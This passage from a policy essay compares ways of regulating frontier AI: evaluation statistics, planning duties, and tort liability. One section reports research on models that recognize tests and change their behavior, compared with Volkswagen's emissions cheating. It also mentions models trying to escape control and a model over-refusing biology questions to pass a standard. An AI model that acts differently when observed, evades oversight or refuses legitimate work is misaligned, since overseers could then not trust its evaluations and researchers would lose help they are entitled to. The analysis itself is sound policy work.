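SB 53 penalizes missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own safety framework, so it does not use this definition as an outcome standard. A developer that followed its framework and reported everything could contribute to a disaster without owing a penalty under the statute. The original New York act came closer to an outcome standard because it prohibited a developer from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the 2026 amendment removed that prohibition. Enforcing it before any harm occurred would have required a prediction. The FRONTIER Act's test of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk would also require one.

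### How many clean tests are enough

Regulators would rely heavily on model evaluations for such predictions. In these evaluations, evaluators give a model substitute tasks and record what it does. Even if those tasks predicted the real danger perfectly, ruling out rare failures would take very many trials.

Suppose evaluators run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true probability of failure in each trial is p, the chance of a completely clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

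(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 10,000 it could be as high as 0.03%. Evaluators need about three million trials without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total to support the same claim.

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be much lower, but a regulator has to consider how high it could be. If a model passes 10,000 trials and malicious users then make a million attempts in a year, the test result is compatible with up to about 300 successes.

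Software can run three million short conversations, but trials closer to the real danger need people to attempt laboratory tasks with a model's help. Even if all 100 novices in such a trial fail, the success rate among similar novices could still be 3%.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Deliberate attackers break these assumptions because they don't choose their requests at random. They keep trying until something works, then reuse and share it. If a safeguard fails for one wording in ten million, three million random trials have about a 74% chance of missing that wording. Once an attacker finds it, the safeguard fails nearly every time for anyone who uses it.

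Evaluators can also overcount their evidence. If they produce three million prompts by rewording 300 questions, the model may pass or fail all versions of a question together. The test then provides little more evidence than 300 trials would, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Hiring skilled attackers to look for weaknesses is better than random testing, but no formula converts two weeks of unsuccessful attacks into a failure rate.

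The way people use a model also changes after it is tested. Coglianese and Nash describe this problem in fire safety, where engineers predict that a sprinkler system will protect a building, but the building then deteriorates or its owner puts it to a different use. People find new uses for an AI model much faster than for a building, and they connect it to software that did not exist when evaluators tested it. New York's original act tried to address this by requiring developers to describe how they would test whether modifying a model, giving it more computing power or combining it with other software could make it more dangerous. That would have broadened the testing, but developers still could not have tested uses that nobody had thought of.

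### Models that recognize tests

If a model behaves differently during a test, more trials only measure its test behavior more precisely. Some models can now distinguish evaluations from real use and change their behavior, according to the International AI Safety Report's press release, carried by AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark whose authors include UK government researchers, points out that the error can go either way. A model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it recognizes a simulation without consequences.

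*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one evaluation. It also describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organization, trained models not to misbehave covertly. Covert misbehavior fell, but the models became more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognizing the tests. Less advanced models can recognize tests too. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 openly available models and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of this awareness was measured.

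How much models change their behavior when they recognize a test is less clear. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, since the tasks that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways. If suspicion caused the whole gap and arose in a fifth of episodes, the measured unsafe rate would be about 36%, compared with a true rate of 39%. An error of that size would matter less than the uncertainty about attackers. *SayDo* also found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test, guessed that it was supposed to follow a hazardous instruction, and followed it.

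*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues that also found little change in behavior when reasoning models voiced awareness of being tested. These results are somewhat reassuring, but they concern only awareness that models express, and a model could recognize a test without writing anything about it.

The same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developers intended) because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. A strict outcome standard would have to specify what happens in such a case. The developer could release the model if the government had to prove it dangerous, but not if the developer had to prove it safe. Two laws with the same numerical limit could therefore differ greatly in strictness depending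 on who has the burden of proof.

Researchers are working on better tests. In one experiment, Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognized a test, then altered its internal activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. Outside evaluators could use this method only if the developer gave them access to the model's internals. The IAPS policy brief *Evaluation Awareness* recommends standard access for independent evaluators, model reasoning that humans can read, and stronger safeguards after release.

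### Volkswagen's engines and New Zealand's houses

Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently during a test. They had to meet the Environmental Protection Agency's limit on nitrogen oxides, and the company installed software that detected the laboratory test and reduced emissions while it ran. According to The Regulatory Review, Volkswagen evaded the standard for seven years. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the resulting judgment at $14.7 billion.

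The agency had already encountered this trick in 1998, when it sued the leading makers of heavy-duty diesel engines. They agreed to pay $83 million, the agency's largest settlement up to then. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* describes a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but after some time on the road their computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to make them more responsive. In both cases, the test was predictable and a computer could distinguish its conditions from normal driving.

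The problem of Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests applies quite directly to AI, and so does the obvious remedy of making tests less predictable and comparing the results with ordinary use. But a car pollutes every day, and anyone with the right instruments can measure its exhaust on a public road, while a model's dangerous behavior might appear in one conversation out of many millions. Volkswagen's deception was also deliberate, so a court could punish those responsible. A model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone at the developer intending it.

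New Zealand's performance-based building code, adopted in the early 1990s, failed in a way that did not depend on cheating. It required buildings to keep water out but left builders considerable freedom over how. Many used new kinds of cladding over untreated timber. Water got behind the cladding and rotted the frames, often for years before the owners noticed. The crisis affected up to nearly 90,000 buildings, according to *What Volkswagen Reveals*. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate of $11.3 billion for the financial liability.

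*Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* notes that in 2004 New Zealand replaced its system of building regulation with a stricter one that was still performance-based. Under the old system, an inspector could approve a house years before anyone knew whether it would stay dry. An AI model's safeguards may likewise look sound at release and fail once users have had time to experiment. New Zealand could count its leaky houses, repair many of them and rewrite the code, but a country might not get the same chance after an engineered epidemic.

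Coglianese's essay on pitfalls identifies four limits of outcome standards: conflict, fraud and gaming, "teaching to the test", and tunnel vision. Conflict persists because a flexible standard doesn't remove the underlying disagreement. For example, environmental groups and businesses have both sued over the EPA's emissions limits. In teaching to the test, a company meets the letter of the standard in whatever way suits it, even if that does little for the standard's purpose. This is legal, unlike Volkswagen's emissions fraud. AI developers are unusually well placed to do it, since they can train a model on problems that closely resemble the test.

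Tunnel vision occurs when regulators measure one goal and companies sacrifice another to reach it. US regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Many adults struggled with them too and left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to require that adults be able to use them too. An AI standard that counted only refusals of dangerous biology questions could go wrong in the same way. A developer could pass by making its model refuse nearly all biology questions, and frustrated researchers might move to a model with weaker safeguards. Coglianese accepts that any form of regulation can have these problems, but thinks a narrow focus on specified goals can make some of them more likely.

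### Where outcome tests suit AI

Outcome tests work much better for AI products with one well-defined job. Coglianese and Crum, who doubt that uniform tests can work for general-purpose models, think it reasonable to require an AI-assisted braking system to pass the same performance test as any other brakes. Engineers can measure stopping distance directly, on a track that resembles a road. Crashes are also common enough that regulators can learn when a test is missing something.

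The test must still cover the conditions in which people use the product. In 2018 an autonomous vehicle struck and killed a woman crossing a street in Arizona at night. Its AI had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or an unknown object. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plans might have led to more night-time testing. A regulator could set an outcome standard that requires such vehicles to stop for pedestrians in the dark, whatever sensors they use.

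For frontier models, regulators could set standards for smaller results that they can measure quickly. They could hire a team to try to steal a model's weights within a month, or measure how often its safeguards fail against new attacks that the developer has not seen. They could also time how long the developer takes to block an account that is misusing the model. Each standard would leave the method to the developer, and officials could repeat the test as the model and its uses changed. The tests would not give the probability of a catastrophe, but a developer that did badly would have a specific weakness to fix before release.

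Counting safety incidents after release would be less reliable. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the FRONTIER Act, observes that reports of models trying to escape control could fall because the models have stopped trying or because they try only when nobody is watching. A standard that rewarded low numbers would also give developers a reason not to look hard for incidents.

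## Requirements that companies plan for and manage their own risks

When officials don't know which safeguard works and can't measure the result in time, they can require each company to identify its own dangers, write a plan to control them and follow it. Most US frontier AI law takes this approach. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The approach is older than AI law. According to The Regulatory Review, growing interest in using it for high-hazard industries prompted the National Academies' 2018 study.

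American meat plants operate under one such requirement. Government inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled the carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff" that can't detect bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules that also required each plant to write a hazard plan. As Coglianese and Lazer (2003) explain in *Management-Based Regulation*, the plant charts its production process and identifies what could contaminate the food at each stage. It picks out the "critical control points" where it can remove or reduce a hazard, such as a cooking step, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum temperature. Workers check these points on a schedule and record the results. When a reading falls outside a limit, the plant must find and fix the cause and keep the affected meat off the market. Inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples. The government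 publishes guides with examples, but the plant chooses its own limits.

The plant's staff know their equipment better than an inspector does, and managers are more likely to obey rules they wrote themselves. Planning also forces a company to look for problems. Otherwise, it may never find a fix that would save it money, because searching takes resources and might turn up nothing. But a company can also use its inside knowledge to hide hazards, and those that only it could find are the easiest to leave out of the plan.

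### When a planning duty makes sense

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best form of regulation depends on how cheaply the government can measure results and how much the regulated companies have in common. If officials can measure results cheaply, an outcome standard will usually work. If companies operate in similar ways and their technology is stable, officials can find and prescribe one good method. The case for a management-based requirement is strongest when results are hard to measure and companies differ too much, or change too fast, for a single rule. Food safety meets both conditions. Laboratory results can arrive after perishable food has left the plant, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted that no two juice processors use the same ingredients, technique and building.

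Coglianese and Crum argue that AI meets the conditions too. AI systems differ in their internal design, training data and uses, all of which keep changing. Regulation works by generalizing, which is difficult when the same technology drives cars, recommends videos and sorts job applications. Their metaphor of a leash conveys responsibility as well as flexibility, because a leash, unlike a highway guardrail, works only while somebody holds it. Under their proposal, a company would document what its system is for and how it might fail, have people attack it to find weaknesses, and keep watching for harm after release. Coglianese and Crum note that the EU's AI Act already requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management for high-risk systems.

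A leash in this sense can be strict. Coglianese and Crum would base its strictness on the worst that could happen and on how the system has behaved before. If a company's training methods had previously produced models that leaked sensitive data, the regulator might demand more frequent monitoring or require its approval of the company's plan. Coglianese and Crum also accept some prescriptive rules alongside the planning, such as one requiring a chatbot to respond with a crisis hotline when a user asks how to harm themselves.

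Their argument about variety is stronger for AI as a whole than for frontier models. The federal rule on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 workplaces, from drug factories to sewage plants, while only a handful of US firms build frontier models, and they do broadly similar things. But frontier developers' methods are still changing, which favors a planning duty, though perhaps only for a while. If some methods become stable, regulators could prescribe them.

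Because there are so few frontier developers, an agency could also read every plan before it took effect, provided it could hire people who understood the plans. The FDA was short of staff and reviewed fish processors' hazard plans only after the processors had started using them. Canada's regulator had more resources and required approval first.

### From principles to rules

Schuett and colleagues would begin with broad principles and move toward specific rules. In the meantime, they say, regulators and outside bodies should closely oversee how developers apply the principles, and the government should urgently build up its own expertise. In the early years this would work much like a planning duty, because each developer would define "safe and secure" for its own models and officials would judge whether that definition was adequate.

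The proposal rests on seven assumptions. Its authors say that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if these turn out to be wrong.

| Assumption | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change rapidly. | Still holds. Estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient vary widely, and some models can now recognize tests. |
| Many safety practices are new and immature. | Mostly holds. Evaluation methods are unsettled, but controls on access to model weights are mature enough for rules. |
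| Developers are best placed to invent better safety practices. | Mostly holds, because outsiders often lack access to a model's internals. UK government researchers have still contributed to work on models that recognize tests. |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest. | Still holds. A developer earns the revenue from an early release but would bear only part of the cost of a catastrophe. |
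| Regulators have limited expertise and information. | Still holds. Congress has not created a frontier AI regulator, though published frameworks and incident reports give officials more information than they had in 2024. |
| Regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. | Uncertain. Meat inspectors could tell whether a plant followed its plan but not whether the plan was sound. |
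| Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. | Holds for firms that spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on a model. It is less certain for smaller firms, which may soon have dangerous models too. |

The most doubtful assumption is that officials can assess developers' practices. An official who knows too little to write a good test may also fail to notice that a developer's test is bad. But criticizing a plan usually takes less knowledge than writing one, and an official who compares several developers' plans can ask why one omits a danger that the others cover. Comparing plans won't reveal a danger that every developer has missed.

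Schuett and colleagues wanted close oversight from the start because, without it, developers would judge their own compliance with a vague principle. American lawmakers have put planning duties into law faster than they have built an agency able to judge the plans. The outside auditors that developers are to hire by the White House task force's December 31 deadline would provide some of the missing scrutiny, but they would not give the government expertise of its own.

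Schuett and colleagues consider nine safety practices and offer a framework for deciding how specific each requirement should be, at most, and who should specify it. The answers vary between practices and depend largely on how confident officials can be about what works. Three of the practices illustrate this variation below, but their placements are examples, not the authors' verdicts.

Security controls on model weights are the easiest to specify, and an agency could write detailed rules for them now. Model evaluations fall in the middle, and a statute could require testing but leave the protocol to an agency. Responsible capability scaling, in which a developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable, is the hardest to specify because nobody has much experience of which safeguards are enough at each level. The law might therefore state only a principle, let developers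 propose the details and have a regulator challenge them.

### How a frontier AI framework works

A frontier AI framework is a developer's plan for managing the hazards of its models. Its core is usually a promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will not release it without certain safeguards. A developer might, for example, make this promise about models that can help someone make a biological weapon.

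The developer begins by setting a risk threshold, the level of capability that calls for stronger protection. This corresponds to the temperature limit in a meat plant, which can be checked with a thermometer. The developer, however, might choose a threshold such as "substantial help to a novice" and must then decide how much help is substantial.

Next the developer evaluates the model. The developer chooses the tasks, the people who attempt them, the software the model can use and how long the testers keep trying, all of which affect the result. A model that fails with a simple prompt might succeed after an expert has spent a week improving the prompt, and a model trained to refuse dangerous questions might still be able to answer them. Because tests can miss abilities, a cautious developer would act on a score well below the one that worries it.

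If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. The developer might filter dangerous requests, check the identity of users who want help with advanced biology, and tighten security around the model's weights. It also has to decide what evidence would show that the safeguards work.

Then someone decides whether to release the model. The framework might give this decision to the chief executive, a committee or a safety officer with a veto. It might also allow exceptions, for instance if a competitor has already released a similar model without the safeguards.

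After release, the developer revises the framework as it learns from incidents and new research. The developer needs this freedom because a fixed plan would soon be out of date. But it could also use a revision to raise a threshold just before its next model would cross it.

The table shows two hypothetical frameworks that cover all five stages.

| Stage | Demanding framework | Weak framework |
|---|---|---|
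| Risk threshold | Novices using the model do clearly better on laboratory tasks than novices using a search engine. | The model, without human help, produces a complete and correct design for a weapon. |
| Evaluation | Outside experts spend six weeks testing a version with its refusals removed. | Employees put 200 written questions to the finished product once. |
| Safeguard | The model stays unreleased until hired attackers have tried for a month and failed to get past the filter. | The developer installs a filter. |
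| Release decision | A safety officer can block release and must give written reasons for approving it. | The chief executive considers the test results. |
| Revision | A weaker threshold takes effect after 90 days and only after outside review. | The developer may post a new version at any time. |

The developer with the weak framework could train its staff, keep every record and publish every result, and an auditor who compared its conduct with its framework would find no breach. A failure at one stage can also make good work at other stages useless. If the 200 questions never reveal the dangerous ability, the model never reaches the threshold, and even excellent safeguards stay unused.

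### Following a plan and having an adequate one

A law can require a company to make a plan, to follow its plan, or to have a plan that is good enough. Companies can behave very differently depending on which of these the law requires.

Massachusetts's toxic chemicals law requires only planning. A factory that uses large quantities of listed chemicals must study how to use less and have a state-authorized planner certify the plan. It need not carry out the plan or show it to the public. Even so, Coglianese and Lazer report that about 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Apparently, the effort of finding those projects had kept the facilities from doing them earlier. The result is encouraging only where a company's interests overlap with the public's, because such a law gives a factory no reason to adopt a change that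 loses money.

A duty to follow the plan addresses that problem but creates another, which Coglianese and Lazer explain with a simple model. A company does not know what planning will reveal until it has done it. Let C be the cost of planning and M the company's gain or loss from carrying out the plan. Left alone, the company plans if the expected value of M is greater than C. In their example, planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would earn the company $1 million. It also has a 10% chance of revealing one that would help the public but cost the company $2 million. If the company is free to ignore the costly change, then

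E(M) = 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000

If the government will make it carry out whatever it finds, then

E(M) = 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

A company that would have spent up to $100,000 on planning now prefers not to plan. To restore the planning, the government must also require it and make the expected penalty for not planning exceed C plus $100,000. Once the plan is finished, the company will pay for the $2 million change only if it expects to lose more than $2 million, including penalties, by ignoring the plan.

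The sums could be far larger for a frontier developer. If its framework required a delay that would cost it $500 million in revenue, a fine of a few million dollars would not make it wait, although fear of lawsuits or of losing customers might. A duty to follow one's own plan also penalizes ambitious plans, because it is much easier to prove that a developer broke a promise to stop training when a test score passes a certain number than a promise to "consider appropriate measures". SB 53 has this weakness because it sets no minimum level of safety that a developer's framework must achieve.

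The meat industry's experience shows how far following a plan can be from having an adequate one. Agriculture Department inspectors were present in every plant, but they could judge only whether the plant was following its plan. Few knew enough about microbes to judge the plan's design. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. When the department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 of them. In 42 cases the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete, so the plan could have missed a danger even if workers followed it exactly. The 47 plants were slightly less than 1% of the total and may not have been typical, but a failure rate that high is hard to dismiss.

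Fish processors had less supervision. The FDA visited them once a year and usually examined one product line. In about half of the inspections that line was not running, so the inspector could review only the company's paperwork. Three years after the requirement began, most processors still had plans that did not comply.

A government that requires companies to have an adequate plan must define "adequate", which it can do in several ways. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents lists eight subjects that operating procedures must cover, including emergency shutdown and equipment inspections. The list prevents obvious omissions, but a company can still cover every subject poorly. The Agriculture Department added limits on salmonella and *E. coli* to its planning rule, so that a plant with a well-written plan could still fail if its meat was contaminated. An agency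 can also approve or reject each plan on its merits.

If the criteria are vague, inspectors may apply them inconsistently or give in to the companies they inspect. If they are very detailed, companies lose the freedom that justified a planning duty. More fundamentally, Coglianese and Lazer point out that the conditions that rule out other forms of regulation also make good management hard to recognize. For example, an agency that doesn't know which safeguards would prevent an AI-assisted epidemic will have trouble judging whether a company's plan would prevent one.

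### Evidence from pollution and food safety

The best evidence that planning duties can work comes from *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007). Fourteen US states adopted these duties for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, and the study compared changes at plants subject to them with changes at other plants, using a sample of just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants with a planning duty cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. The difference compared with similar facilities was nearly 60,000 pounds, according to Coglianese and Nash in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. This comparison is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after figure, because a nationwide trend would have affected both groups. But a total in pounds counts mildly and highly poisonous chemicals equally.

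The release data also come from the plants themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* warns that monitoring can raise or lower reported releases depending on whether regulators can verify them. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, add that the Clean Air Act covers about half of reported releases by weight, so its effects are easy to mistake for those of a state program. They therefore excluded chemicals subject to other regulation and followed nearly 6,500 plants for 16 years. State programs of advice, grants, fees and penalties reduced releases by 11% to 15%. These programs did not impose planning duties, but they are relevant to enforcing such duties because fees and penalties for failing to report affected only the chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

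The benefits may also fade. *Does Pollution Prevention Reduce Toxic Releases?* studied factories that voluntarily adopted pollution-prevention techniques between 1991 and 2001. Releases fell substantially, but the effect of a new technique disappeared within four to five years. Factories that kept adopting new techniques had lasting reductions. The study examined the techniques, not laws that require plans, so it is only indirect evidence about planning duties, but it suggests that a company may make the easy improvements first and then stop. A frontier AI framework could lose its value sooner, because models change faster than factories. A duty to revise the framework would help only if the revisions led to new safeguards.

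Other studies collected by Coglianese and Nash had mixed results. In a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities, managers at those whose customers required an environmental management system reported better energy use and recycling and fewer spills than managers at facilities without one, but no difference on other measures. In a voluntary federal program for metal finishers, many of the improvements had happened before the program began. Many researchers and officials at the conference where these studies appeared doubted that planning alone would lead a company to make a large investment or change its business strategy. They thought that would take a prescribed technology or a strict outcome standard. This is a serious concern for frontier AI, where the most important safeguard might be to delay a profitable model. Coglianese and Nash concluded that management-based strategies should be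 used more but are too unreliable to be the main form of environmental protection.

Food-safety plans have a similar record. After meat plants began using them, the government found 10% to 60% less salmonella, depending on the product, and illnesses from the seven main foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these figures do not control for other causes. The limits on bacteria that accompanied the meat rule may also have caused part of these declines.

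Juice is a better test. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a regulated group with the change in a group that the rule did not affect. Using data from 1998 to 2008, they estimated that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year, and they judged that its benefits compared well with its costs. Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* argues that the solution to the juice problem was pasteurization, not hazard planning. It cites the FDA's forecast of $23 million a year in recurring costs, which is roughly $45,000 to $50,000 for each illness prevented on Minor and Parrett's estimate. Both accounts could be right, since companies might decide to pasteurize because they have to write a hazard plan. But if one treatment solves the problem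 for nearly every company, a regulator could require that treatment and spare companies much of the paperwork.

Chemical accidents resemble AI catastrophes more closely than contaminated juice does, because they are rare and can kill many people at once. There is less evidence on whether planning prevents such accidents. Coglianese and Lazer report general agreement that the federal planning rules improved safety practices, and they cite a 40% fall in the chemical industry's damage claims between 1987 and 1997. But the workplace safety agency did not adopt its rule until 1992, and the Environmental Protection Agency until 1996, so about half of that period had passed before either rule existed.

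## General duties and liability for harm

A government can also leave safety entirely to the company and make it pay when someone gets hurt. This is the purest outcome-based approach, because the law specifies neither a safeguard nor a test in advance. In the United States it works mainly through tort law, which lets people sue those who wrongfully injure them. Tort law applies to AI developers without any new statute, but how strict it is depends on what an injured person has to prove.

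### What a claimant must prove

Suppose a novice makes a pathogen with a model's help, and a woman who catches the disease sues the developer.

If she sues for negligence, she must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her illness. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that courts would probably hold developers to the standard of experts. It adds that practices such as outside audits are becoming a baseline for the industry. One well-known but disputed test compares the cost of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by its size, L. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

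B < P × L

By this test, a developer would be negligent if it left out a $2 million filter that would have removed a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage, since the expected damage is $10 million. The probability is hard to estimate for a harm that has never happened. Developers' lawyers will say that nobody could have predicted the harm, and the paper warns courts against accepting this argument from companies that confidently predict their models' benefits.

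A developer's own records may help the claimant. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts already accept a manufacturer's internal safety reports as evidence of what it knew or could have foreseen. It compares AI risk assessments to radio receivers on tugboats. Once receivers became available, operators had a duty to listen for weather warnings, regardless of industry custom. The documents that SB 53 requires developers to write could therefore matter more in court than the statute's own penalties suggest. But the risk of being sued also gives developers a reason to test less or record less.

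Under product liability law, a maker is liable for an item that leaves the factory in a worse state than its design intended, however careful the maker was. This rule rarely applies to an AI model, because every copy is the same. The woman would more likely claim that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), courts still call liability for such defects "strict" but have moved toward a negligence standard, so for a design claim she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The alternative might be the same model trained without virology data, and she would need experts to testify that it would have been safer.

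Under true strict liability, the woman would need to prove only that the model caused her illness, not that anyone was at fault. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, gives the examples of using dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. People who do either must pay for injuries that result, even if they took precautions, because the law treats these activities as "abnormally dangerous", meaning uncommon and very risky to others even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that the law should treat frontier AI development the same way.

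### Why liability appeals to both sides

Ordinary negligence law appeals to people who want light regulation because developers can release a model without anyone's permission. No agency has to guess which dangers are real, and large companies have no regulator to capture. Courts rule on harms that have already happened, and a careful developer whose models hurt nobody pays little.

People who want strict regulation like liability because a company that must pay for all the harm it causes has to keep looking for dangers that no official has thought of, while one that only has to satisfy an inspector can stop there. Strict liability also covers harm that nobody yet knows how to prevent. A developer that followed every known safety practice would probably not be negligent, but under strict liability it would still have to pay, which would give it a reason to fund safety research or delay the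 model.

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be the main tool of AI governance because it directly addresses the central problem of frontier AI. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who saw tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until the government set up proper regulation.

Two people can therefore both support "liability" and want very different laws. One may want claimants to have to prove fault and recover only limited damages, while the other may want developers to pay for all harm. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care was closer to the first, while the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models.

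### When the harm exceeds what the company can pay

Even if the law sets no cap on liability, bankruptcy limits what a developer pays. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm, and its developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. The expected harm is $500 million, but the developer's expected liability is at most $50 million.

Expected harm = 0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million

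Expected bill = 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

The developer bears a tenth of the expected harm. The table shows how much the public and the developer would each gain from a safeguard that halved the probability of the disaster.

| | Expected cost without the safeguard | Expected cost with it | Most it is worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million |
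| Developer under strict liability | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Developer under negligence, if courts treat the safeguard as reasonable care | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |

A $100 million safeguard would be well worth its cost to the public, but the developer would not buy it under either form of liability. Negligence gives the developer a slightly stronger incentive than strict liability here, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. That advantage disappears if courts don't know enough to require the safeguard, whereas strict liability would still give the developer a $25 million incentive to adopt it.

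The developer also has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller unless it can bring the harm below $50 billion. Cutting the harm from $500 billion to $100 billion would greatly benefit the public but would not save the developer any money. Weil's essay in Noema gives the example of a system that kills a million people, causing damages that would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. If that is right, this is a large gap in the law.

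The calculation includes only a developer's financial motives. Executives also have reputations to protect, and they could die in an epidemic like anyone else. But competitors and investors put pressure on them to be less careful, and any care they take out of conscience is not a result of liability law.

### Compulsory insurance

One remedy is to make developers buy insurance, so that more money is available to victims. Weil would require more coverage as a model's dangerous capabilities increase, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. If the developer in the example had to buy a $100 billion policy on top of its own $50 billion, the policy would cost at least $100 million, raising the developer's total expected cost from $50 million to $150 million. That would still leave $350 billion of the harm uncovered. The insurer would also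 want to inspect the developer's safeguards and could charge less for good ones.

It isn't clear that anyone would sell such a policy, because insurers usually set prices from records of past losses and there are none for AI catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, but that "catastrophic risks are another story". Its author has argued elsewhere that liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents should be "strict, limited, and exclusive". The developer alone would pay, regardless of fault, but only up to a cap. A cap makes insurance easier to sell because the insurer knows its largest possible loss, but it also gives the developer no reason to prevent harm above the cap.

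Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its mistakes. *Acting with AI* (2026) says insurance risks creating this problem, known as moral hazard, unless liability also depends on checks of how the system works. If an insurer can't distinguish a careful developer from a careless one, it will charge both the same premium, and neither will gain by being safer.

### Punitive damages for near misses

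Weil also proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When a model causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk the developer took.

Suppose the developer's model also has a 10% chance of causing a near miss with $100 million in damage. Of the $500 million in expected harm from the catastrophe, the developer would never pay $450 million. To recover that amount through near misses, a court would have to set

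Punitive damages = $450 million ÷ 0.10 = $4.5 billion

The developer can afford this, and its expected costs now equal the expected harm it causes. But the method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If the chance of a near miss were 0.5%, the court would need to award $90 billion, which the developer could not pay.

Existing law is a serious obstacle to the award in the example, which would be 45 times the ordinary damages. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* says current US law greatly limits punitive damages, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards far above nine times the ordinary damages would rarely be constitutional. The court would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that had not occurred. If it estimated the probability at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the right award would fall from $4.5 billion to $450 million, and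 no jury could confidently choose between the two.

Weil accepts that his proposal could also give developers strong incentives to prevent near misses, or "warning shots", while doing little to prevent the catastrophe itself. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of the uninsurable catastrophe. This is a sensible limit, but a court would need to understand the model well enough to apply it.

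### Causation, open weights and delay

Even a developer that can afford to pay damages owes nothing if the claimant can't prove that its model caused the harm. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In a lawsuit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, the complaint quoted by Courthouse News alleges that the deaths would not have occurred "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT. Lawyers in that case can read his conversations and argue about their effect. After an epidemic, investigators might not find the person who made the pathogen or that person's conversations with a model.

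If they do find that person, the developer can argue that a criminal's free choice broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes allowing this defense only when the user got past the safeguards with a sophisticated attack. Without this limit, developers could install weak safeguards and blame whoever defeated them.

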